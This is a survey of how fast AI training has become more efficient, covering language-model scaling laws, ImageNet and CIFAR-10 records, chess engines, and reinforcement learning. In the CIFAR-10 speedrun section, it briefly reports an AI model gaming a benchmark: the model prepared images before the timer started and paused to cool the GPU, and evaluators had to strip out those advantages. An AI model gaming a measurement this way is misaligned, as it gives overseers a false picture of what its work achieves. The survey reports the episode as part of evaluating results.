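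All of these formulas use the date as a proxy for discoveries. But compute budgets rose steadily over the same years, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that this growth, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured gains. If so, the fitted yearly rate would hold only while budgets keep growing at the same pace. The chosen formula also treats the gain as the same at every scale. The researchers tested a version in which progress comes only from changing exponents, but it predicted little better than a formula with no progress.

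### Capability-index models

Loss on a fixed text is comparable across many years, but most people care more about what a model can do. Benchmarks measure that, but each one is useful only for a limited time. Early models all score near the bottom and later ones near the top, so the benchmark no longer separates them. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They modelled each score as

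score = σ(s × (θ − d)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With s = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

Models can be compared on one scale because the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap. If one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark link all three. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which left 1,324 scores, and chose the values of θ, d and s that best reproduced them. The predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty is multiplied by a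 positive number and every s is divided by it. To fix the scale, they therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an s of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

Nothing in this first stage involves compute or dates. They enter in the second stage, where

θ = k × ln C + q

C is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and q is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in the compute they took, so the slope of θ against ln C is k. They then calculated q for every model and measured how fast it rose among the most capable models of their time. If q rises by Δq in a year, matching that improvement with compute alone would take

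yearly gain = e^(Δq/k)

times as much. Their averages were k = 0.168 and Δq = 0.297, for a gain of about 6× a year. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it matter a great deal. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4×, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 0.12 and 20×.

A simpler version estimates everything in one regression of capability on log compute and release date:

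θ = k × ln C + r × t + constant

The yearly gain is then e^(r/k), which came to about 20×. However, newer models usually also have more compute, so a regression can barely separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Leaving out the date when estimating k makes this worse, because the gains from better algorithms are then attributed to compute. When Ho and colleagues also tried this, k rose to 0.22 and the yearly gain at the capability frontier fell to 2.7×. Estimating k within families avoids the problem, but only 12 models were available.

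The same accounting works with other measures of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, 2025) uses the time horizon defined by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For example, if the horizon doubles twice a year and each doubling of effective compute adds half a doubling to the horizon, effective compute must be doubling four times a year. If training compute doubles twice a year, better algorithms account for the other two doublings, a gain of 4× a year.

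All these calculations treat capability as a single number that rises linearly with log compute. They also assume that k is the same for every developer and does not change as methods improve. If k rose, the gain would depend on scale, but Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for that.

### Data requirements and the choice of measure

| Method | Capability data | Compute data |
|---|---|---|
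| Retraining | One test, which the researchers run themselves | FLOP counted during training |
| Frontier lines | A score shared by many models | An estimated total for each model |
| Scaling law with a time term | Loss on the same text | Parameters and training data, separately |
| Capability index | Scores on several overlapping benchmarks | An estimated total for each model, and families with a common recipe |

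Every method also needs a date for each model. Compute is usually the hardest data to obtain, because many developers do not publish it. MIRI's dataset, for example, has no compute estimate for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is therefore the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although weaker models had probably passed some of those levels earlier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* could use only about 60% of the more than 400 models collected for it.

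The units of a capability measure do not affect the result. If every index score doubled, Δq and k would both double and the yearly gain would stay the same. Different measures yield different rates because an improvement can affect one measure more than another. Suppose in one year developers cut the pretraining compute needed for a given loss by 3×, and also find a fine-tuning method worth another 4× in compute on a benchmark. The correct rate is 3× if capability is measured by loss and 12× if it is measured by benchmark score.

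Loss is a biased measure because it depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text. In one reproduction of a small GPT-3 model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources without enlarging the dataset cut perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. Benchmark scores can rise because a developer trained a model for that kind of test, or because the model reasons for longer before it answers. MIRI used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but generally counted only pretraining compute, which makes recent models look more efficient.

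A composite index depends on which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them. The Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to ten benchmarks, including tests of tool use that hardly any developers trained for two years earlier. Older models do badly on these tests, which makes later progress look faster. In the index of Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the capability scores.

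For these reasons, two estimates can agree without confirming each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools a rate for pretraining with one inferred from falling inference prices, partly because the two are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to treating such agreement as confirmation. It lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, two of which are for training and the third for inference. The objection is sound because training and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions, for example when a developer trains a smaller model for longer.

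## How much less compute does image classification need than in 2012?

The standard version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, according to Codesota's *ImageNet-1K*. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

The main result of *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* is that by 2019 a network could reach AlexNet's score with 44 times less training compute. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source copies of AlexNet and 14 later networks, and got the figures for a fifteenth, EfficientNet, from its developers. Five of the later networks each needed less compute than any network before them.

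| Network | Released | Epochs to reach AlexNet's score | Billion FLOP per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of these records. The gains follow from the other columns. Learning from an image takes about three times as much compute as classifying it, so the totals are

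AlexNet: 3 × 0.77 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 = 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet-b0: 3 × 0.39 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 4 = 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP

and the first is 44 times the second. The per-image figures appear to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. That would make every total about half of what it should be, but it does not affect the ratios.

The 44-fold reduction in compute from AlexNet to EfficientNet amounts to 5.46 halvings in 84 months, or one every 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to all six records gives a halving time of 15.8 months, which matches the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report.

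OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* assumes that the number of FLOP a dollar buys doubles every two years, a common reading of Moore's law. Over seven years, that is a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11. Combining this hardware gain with the algorithmic gain, the cost of training a network to AlexNet's level would have fallen about 500-fold. OpenAI notes that the hardware trend had recently slowed, so the true fall in cost may have been smaller.

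### What each record-holder changed

Some of these networks needed fewer epochs, or passes through the data, and others used less compute per image. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed only 8 epochs instead of 90. Its design was inspired by sparsity, which means leaving out many of the possible connections between units.

MobileNet was designed to run on phones. It splits each convolution, the main filtering step in an image network, into two steps that together need less compute. The first filters each channel of the image separately, and the second mixes the channels. ShuffleNet made the mixing step sparse and added residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Its second version refined the design. An automated search chose EfficientNet's basic architecture, and a fixed rule then set its depth, width and image resolution together. EfficientNet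 uses more compute per image than ShuffleNet but trains in a fifth as many epochs.

Hernandez and Brown also credit batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors had reported that it cut the compute needed to match an earlier network by a factor of 14. When Hernandez and Brown trained a ShuffleNet without it, the network learned nothing. But they ran few such tests and did not estimate how much each technique contributed to the factor of 44.

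Part of the gain came from choosing a network of the right size for the target. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet, and a scaled-down version reached AlexNet's score with 2.1 times less compute. Two of the later networks, VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50, took more compute than AlexNet to reach that score. They were designed for higher final accuracy, which this comparison doesn't count.

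The factor of 44 leaves out the compute spent on EfficientNet's architecture search, because Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run. They still think the factor is probably too low, mainly because they measured progress from AlexNet and so excluded AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods. They also tuned the newer networks very little for this target, and their copy of AlexNet started from better initial values than the original did.

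### Harder targets

Hernandez and Brown made a quicker comparison at ResNet-50's score of 92.9% top-5 accuracy. They reported that the compute needed to reach it fell by a factor of 10 in four years, with a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised that the halving time was so close to the one for AlexNet's score.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. If the gain were tenfold in exactly four years, the compute needed would have halved every 14 months. OpenAI's public list also gives the gain as 10×, but it lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the EfficientNet that matched it, a ratio of 23. A 23× gain over the same four years would bring the halving time below 11 months.

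Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated halving times for a wider range of targets. They used top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a network's first guess is correct. The halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60%, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months, or about three weeks, for 88%. The last figure is weak evidence of the pace of research, because the best networks trained without extra data had reached only about 87%.

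### Nine months or sixteen?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated these halving times by fitting a scaling law with a time term to the published results of about a hundred networks. They left out reimplementations of older networks, whose reported results they considered unreliable, and networks designed by architecture search, which may scale differently.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate is that the compute requirement halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This follows roughly from two fitted numbers. A year of progress adds 0.159 to the part of the formula that represents effective compute, and doubling the actual compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Progress is therefore equivalent to doubling compute every 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. The nine-month figure is the mean they got by repeating the fit on resampled data, 8.95 months.

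The estimated rate is 2.5× a year, with an interval from 1.4× to 10×. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a halving every 16 months, or 1.7× a year, falls inside it. The interval is too wide to establish that the two rates differ.

Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless offer two reasons for the gap, and neither is fully convincing. One is that AlexNet's score is an easy target. But AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and for a target that low their own formula still gives a halving time of less than eight months. The other is that new software libraries made training faster, which retraining old networks with modern software would hide. Faster libraries save time without changing the number of operations, so they should matter only for networks whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from hours of GPU use. (GPUs are the chips on which developers train most neural networks.)

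A likelier reason is that the studies measured different things. Hernandez and Brown tracked the least compute needed to reach one old score, and five networks determined their trend. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the average improvement across many networks, most of them trained for the highest possible accuracy. From the same analysis, they attributed about as much of the field's progress to algorithms as to more compute.

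Neither estimate covers recent years, since the records end in 2019 and the larger dataset ends in 2022. No later estimate for vision has become standard. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research output, still used the nine-month figure for vision.

### A 1989 network with modern training

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 for the blog post *Deep Neural Nets* to see how much 33 years of research could improve it. The original images are probably lost, so he made a substitute dataset of the same size from a later collection of digits. He then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the network almost unchanged.

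| Technique added | Passes through the data | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 method) | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function for classification | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a modern optimizer | 23 | 72 |
| Randomly shifting the training images by a pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) and a simpler activation function | 80 | 32 |

Mistakes fell by about 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this result as requiring no additional compute, but the final version trained for almost four times as long as the first.

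Another run gives a rough lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. Karpathy trained the 1989 version on about seven times as many images for 100 passes, and it still made 54 mistakes, compared with 32 for the modern version. The 1989 version processed 5 million images in total and the modern one 583,000, so the old method did worse with 8.6 times as much compute. The gain is therefore above 8.6, unless a larger network would have used the extra compute better.

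The factor of 8.6 is a minimum. It looks small for 33 years, but this network has fewer than 10,000 parameters, and Karpathy points out that residual connections and batch normalization help mainly in much larger networks. He also tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, but it could not match the old design with the same compute.

### Speed contests

Training contests give more recent evidence, but they usually measure time or money instead of FLOP. In DAWNBench, which Stanford University started in 2017, entrants had to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. According to Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* results table, the first entry took more than 13 days and cost $2,323. The fastest, from Alibaba in March 2020, took 2 minutes and 38 seconds on 16 large cloud machines.

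That is a speed-up of more than 7,000×, but much of it came from using more and better chips. Two entries from early 2018 allow a fairer comparison, because both trained ResNet-50 on eight of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. The January entry took 14.6 hours and the April one just under 3 hours. The teaching and research group fast.ai, which made the April entry, credited modern techniques, including some from papers it thought other researchers had overlooked (*Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, 2018).

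MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* lists a target of 75.9% top-1 accuracy for ImageNet in MLPerf, a later contest. MosaicML's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* reports a training time of 23.8 minutes to that score on eight A100 GPUs, the generation after the V100. MLPerf has since moved on to other tasks, and NVIDIA's list of the seven areas in version 5.0 does not include image classification.

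People still compete to train a model to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes, in the shortest time on a single GPU. When DAWNBench's version of the contest closed in April 2018, the best time on one GPU was 341 seconds, according to the business association Cambridge Network. David Page then reached the target in 79 seconds on one V100, as the cloud company Lambda reports in *ResNet9*. The A100 has since been the standard chip for the contest, and *hlb-CIFAR10* cut its time on that chip from 18.1 seconds to about 6.3. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) cut the time again, and Jordan later reached 2.59 seconds with a new optimizer called Muon.

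Jordan also reports FLOP, so one of these results can be read as a compute-equivalent gain. In *cifar10-airbench*, his collection of record-setting programs, standard training of an 18-layer ResNet to 96% accuracy takes 32.3 × 10^15 FLOP and seven minutes. His fastest method takes 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP and 27.3 seconds. Compute fell by a factor of about 10. Time fell by a larger factor, about 15, because the faster program also performed about 1.5 times as many FLOP per second.

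As of July 2026, the CIFAR-10 speedrun record is 1.83 seconds, set by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the research group Fulcrum (2026) asked three models to beat the previous best of 1.98 seconds, set by a company called Hiverge, and only Fable 5 succeeded. Its main idea was to start training on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels and enlarge them in stages. This trick is common in ImageNet contests, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records.

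Fable's original program would have scored 1.77 seconds, because it prepared the training images before the clock started. It also paused for a minute before each timed run to let the GPU cool. Fulcrum removed these advantages and averaged the time over 200 runs.

Training time on the same type of GPU fell from Jordan's 3.29 seconds in April 2024 to Fable's 1.83 seconds 27 months later, a factor of 1.8, or a halving about every 32 months. This is half the pace Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet, even though it includes savings from better use of the chip. However, the contest has few entrants, and there is little left to cut from a run of under two seconds.

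## How much more efficient have game-playing and reinforcement learning systems become?

In reinforcement learning, the learner, called an agent, produces its own training data, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed collection of photographs. The agent acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world and receives a reward, such as points. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded actions more likely.

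Training an agent takes computation and experience, which is counted in actions or game frames. Sample efficiency measures how little experience an agent needs to reach a given performance. It matters most for robots, which are slow and can break. In a simulator, experience is easy to generate, and compute is usually the tighter limit.

Changes that reduce the experience an agent needs can increase the compute needed to train it. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, gives the example of Rainbow, a 2017 agent that plays Atari video games. Researchers later retuned Rainbow to update its network more often per frame of play, which cut the experience it needed by more than a factor of 10. But one retuned version used 32 times as much compute per frame, so training it on a tenth of the frames would take 3.2 times as much compute overall.

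### Chess and Go programs

Chess programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations, so the compute in the comparisons below is what a program uses while playing, not while training. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 Elo gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

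Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades. Her evidence was very noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of that gain. Go programs had improved by about one stone (one step of handicap) a year for three decades, and she again attributed around half of the improvement to hardware.

Chess ratings lists can mislead about software progress when the hardware also changes. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved to much faster computers and added a new version of the chess program Rybka at about the same time, and the top rating on its list jumped. On another list, which compared versions of Rybka on equal hardware, version 4.1 was about 200 Elo stronger than version 1.1, the leading program of 2006.

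Converting an Elo gain into a compute multiple requires knowing how much the old program gains from each doubling of compute:

compute multiple = 2^(Elo gain / Elo per doubling)

Grace's sources suggest that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 Elo. A gain of 200 Elo is then equivalent to 10 times the compute at 60 Elo per doubling, or about 100 times at 30.

The Elo gained from each doubling of compute also falls as compute grows. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, played against copies of itself with half the thinking time. Four halvings from 17.5 million positions per move lowered its rating by only 97 Elo in total. Near the bottom of the range, a single halving from 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowered it by 335 Elo. A 100 Elo improvement is therefore equivalent to about 16 times the compute at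 the top of the range and only 1.2 times near the bottom.

The same experiment suggests that Stockfish 8 could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1997. Kasparov lost that year to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. PC programs did not reach his level until about 2006.

A simpler method is to give the old program more time until it plays as well as the new one. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with Stockfish and found that version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match version 13, from 2021. This means the compute requirement halved every 19 months. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the result may differ in longer ones. The factor of 32 also excludes the compute used to train the neural network that Stockfish has included since version 12.

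Good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish over the same period, which added 189 Elo to version 3's rating. The gap between the two versions was 379 Elo on a public ratings list and 631 in games against each other. The post divides 189 by these gaps to attribute 30% to 50% of the progress to hardware. This share is too high because both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they reflect only software progress, and the 189 Elo from hardware is additional. Software contributed five doublings and hardware three, measured in compute.

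| Programs compared | Elo per year from software | Elo per year from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chess programs, four decades to 2013 (Grace) | About 25 | About 25 |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, 2013–2021 | 47 | 24 |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 and 17.1, 2011–2025 | 35 | Held fixed |

The last row uses ratings quoted in a forum post, *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

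In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) give hardware a much larger role. Ratings of chess programs rose by 37.6 Elo a year from 1957 to 2019, and a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo. For Go, the gain was 246. They conclude that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess performance. But newer programs also had better software, and this kind of analysis can attribute the gains from software to compute. The tests on equal hardware avoid this problem and show large gains from software alone.

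Those tests cannot measure the gap between modern programs and much older ones, though. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, which shows that it is weaker but not by how much.

### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

DeepMind's Go programs learned to play by training neural networks, so their training compute can be compared. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (2018) notes that AlphaGo Zero played better than AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version, with less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* puts a number on the next step. AlphaZero, released about a year after AlphaGo Zero, took 4.4 times less compute for its whole training run, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The gain is

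4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 7.9

or about 8× in a year.

Hernandez and Brown's other case is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it over ten months, changing the network along the way, and then trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. Two months after the original agent's match, the new one had reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Some of the saving came from a more stable game rather than better algorithms, because the publisher had changed the rules about every two weeks during the original run and the old agent had to keep adapting.

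At face value, the halving times are four months for Go and 25 days for Dota. The Dota rate would mean a gain of about 15,000× a year. Each rate comes from just two systems built by one developer, and a line always fits two points exactly, so its error can't be estimated. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing such short bursts with the trend in image classification, but note that a further 3× gain in Go and 5× in Dota over the following five years would have outpaced that trend.

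*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found that the Elo of AlphaZero-style agents rises predictably with training compute. Researchers could therefore use more points along each training curve to estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one, as they do for language models.

### Experience needed for Atari and simulated robots

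Dorner used frontier lines to track experience instead of compute. For each task and target score, Dorner used training curves from published papers to find how much experience each agent had needed. Dorner also included papers that set no record, assigning each the lowest experience requirement known on its date, so periods of stagnation flatten the trend.

The Atari targets were median scores across 57 games. Sample efficiency on Atari doubled every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, DeepMind's 2015 agent, and every 10 to 18 months across four targets. For simulated robots that receive exact positions and speeds as input, it doubled every 5 to 24 months, with an average of 11. For simulated robots that receive only images, it doubled every 4 to 9 months, with an average of 5.

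Most of the gains came from algorithms that reuse the same experience for several updates, which usually takes more compute. Dorner did not hold compute fixed, so these doubling times cannot be read as halving times for training compute.

The fastest rates, which come from the image-based tasks, are also the least reliable, because those tasks date only from 2018. In one of them, a simulated figure learns to walk. If the trend on that task had continued, an agent would have mastered it from a single sample within six and a half years. Progress on Atari was uneven, with hardly any in 2016 and no new record for the full set of games after 2018. Dorner could not retune the old agents, whose developers had often cared only about the final score, so part of the measured progress may reflect a growing interest in sample efficiency.

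Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious projects increased the experience they used per Atari game 450-fold, from 200 million frames (about 39 days of play) to 90 billion (nearly 48 years). The best median score doubled about every 12 months without a limit on frames, and every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million. Dorner infers that roughly half the progress came from more experience, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

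### Atari with two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark, which dates from 2020, limits an agent to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates this to 1.85 hours of play, about as long as a person needs to become reasonably good. Researchers usually normalise scores so that random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%.

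The table gives normalised scores for two games on which agents still score far below the human player. The normalised scores are calculated from raw scores in *NASDAQ* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026).

| Agent | Year | Alien | Amidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow (enhanced) | 2017 | 8% | 12% |
| SPR | 2020 | 11% | 12% |
| MeanQ | 2022 | 10% | 6% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 13% | 5% |
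| BBF | 2023 | 13% | 12% |
| NASDAQ | 2026 | 14% | 9% |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | 15% | 16% |

Scores on Alien have nearly doubled since Rainbow, but on Amidar most of the later agents did no better than Rainbow. The latest gain on Alien is uncertain, because MeanQ-BBF beat BBF by 112 raw points and the standard deviation across MeanQ-BBF's runs was about 220. Other games are much easier for agents, such as Boxing, where the raw score rose from 28 for Rainbow to 82 for DreamerV3. Agents outscore the human player in some games, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) counts these games for each agent.

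Atari 100k fixes the amount of experience and measures the score, so it can't show how fast sample efficiency has improved unless someone also measures how older agents improve with more play. The benchmark also doesn't limit compute, and the record-holder as of 2025, EfficientZero V2, uses compute to search through possible futures before every action.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

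Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways of doing this, mostly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. They described the share of held-out problems solved, R, as an S-shaped function of the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

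R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes raised the ceiling, A. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The old method could not reach 0.55 with any amount of compute, so the improvement has no finite compute-equivalent gain at that score. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a short test would have favoured the method with the lower ceiling. Other changes, such as averaging the loss differently, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

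Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling now stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, even without the precision fix, so a change's effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Most of the remaining differences were in efficiency. For example, going back to an older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid were the same for both, the older loss function would need 1.16 times as much compute to reach 90% of the possible gain and 1.36 times as much to reach 99%.

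These gains are measured in GPU-hours, not FLOP. One of the largest came from a training schedule that left the chips idle less often, which does not necessarily reduce the number of operations.

Later work casts some doubt on estimates of the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which measures compute in FLOP, finds that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably until scores level off in a very long run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They found theoretical grounds for both as approximations. How well the fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000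 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the score at 100,000, which tested the curve over only a doubling of compute.

Researchers also have not settled which changes raise the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) classifies loss function design as mainly affecting efficiency. In early experiments by Khatri and colleagues, however, a different loss function raised the ceiling substantially, although the effect nearly vanished within ScaleRL.

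Measuring progress without counting compute can also be misleading for language models. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a method that scores each step of a solution by generating many continuations from it. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this beat GRPO, a standard method that gives every token of a solution the same credit, after the same number of training updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated. The step-scoring method finished 14.3 percentage points behind GRPO when both used the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind when both had the same training time.

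## How fast has language-model training become more efficient?

Estimates of the efficiency gain for language models range from less than 2× to about 60× a year. The lowest come from experiments on pretraining alone, while the highest come from comparing finished models on benchmarks and so also reflect post-training and whatever one developer learned from another's model.

### Text prediction from 2012 to 2023

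The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The researchers gathered test results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 usable models. Each model had a score on at least one of three text datasets: WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which come from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly news articles. The models span more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute. Fewer than half are transformers, and most of the others are recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

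The scaling law with a time term gave a halving time of about eight months, or an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year. The preprint's estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version has a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The wider interval is the better guide because it accounts for uncertainty about the formula as well as the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless gives the result as roughly 2× to 6× a year, which matches the preprint's interval.

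One direct comparison gives a similar rate. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 4× a year. But the transformer was an unusually large advance, so the normal rate is probably lower.

The researchers also split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 to check whether progress had sped up. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before. The other splits showed only small differences, and the dataset is too small to detect a modest change.

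### The 22,000-fold total

The same study is the source of a much-quoted total. Between 2014 and 2023, better pretraining methods supposedly improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Nobody measured this gain. The researchers calculated it by extending the estimated rate over the whole period:

log₂ 22,000 = 14.4 halvings, and 14.4 × 8 months = 9.6 years

The total starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute is from that year, although the data span 2012 to 2023. If the compute required had halved every eight months over those eleven years, the total gain would be 2^16.5, or about 93,000×.

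Any error in the rate also compounds. Over 9.6 years, the preprint's interval for the halving time implies a total efficiency gain of 270× to 50 million×. The published interval implies a gain of about 40× to more than 10^17×.

The researchers called the extrapolation naive. No comparison in their dataset shows a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. They did not expect one, because early researchers are unlikely to have trained models with enough compute to make such a large saving possible. They also found no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern technique could match a much larger old one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has since tried to reconstruct a total gain of this size by experiment.

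### Three estimates from 2025

Three studies from 2025 replaced loss with measures of what models can do. Their rates therefore include some of the gains from post-training.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, draws frontier lines through about 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Nine of the twelve lines show compute requirements falling by more than 10× a year. The slowest rate is 2.1×, for a score of 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the fastest is 30,000×, for a score of 45.

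The 45-point line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to the available estimates. That difference is too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. Without this line, Scher's weighted average would fall from 57× a year to about 25×, while the median would stay close to 16×, so the median is the better summary. Scher's best guess, which also draws on other research, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

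Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks. A tenfold saving in that time is a rate of about 40× a year. The newer model benefits from reasoning at length before it answers, which takes extra compute that the training figure does not include. But the two base models were nearly equal in capability before post-training, so longer reasoning cannot explain the whole saving.

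The second study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Their main method gives an estimate of 6× a year, but they also analysed their data in several other ways.

| Method | Rate per year | Range or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main method: compute slope from Llama families, trend among the most capable models | 6× | 1×–50× |
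| Same slope, trend among the models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3×–40× |
| Main method with distilled models included | 5× | 2×–40× |
| Frontier lines for ten capability levels | 10× (median) | 2×–400× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7×–40× |
| Compute slope from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1×–6.5× |

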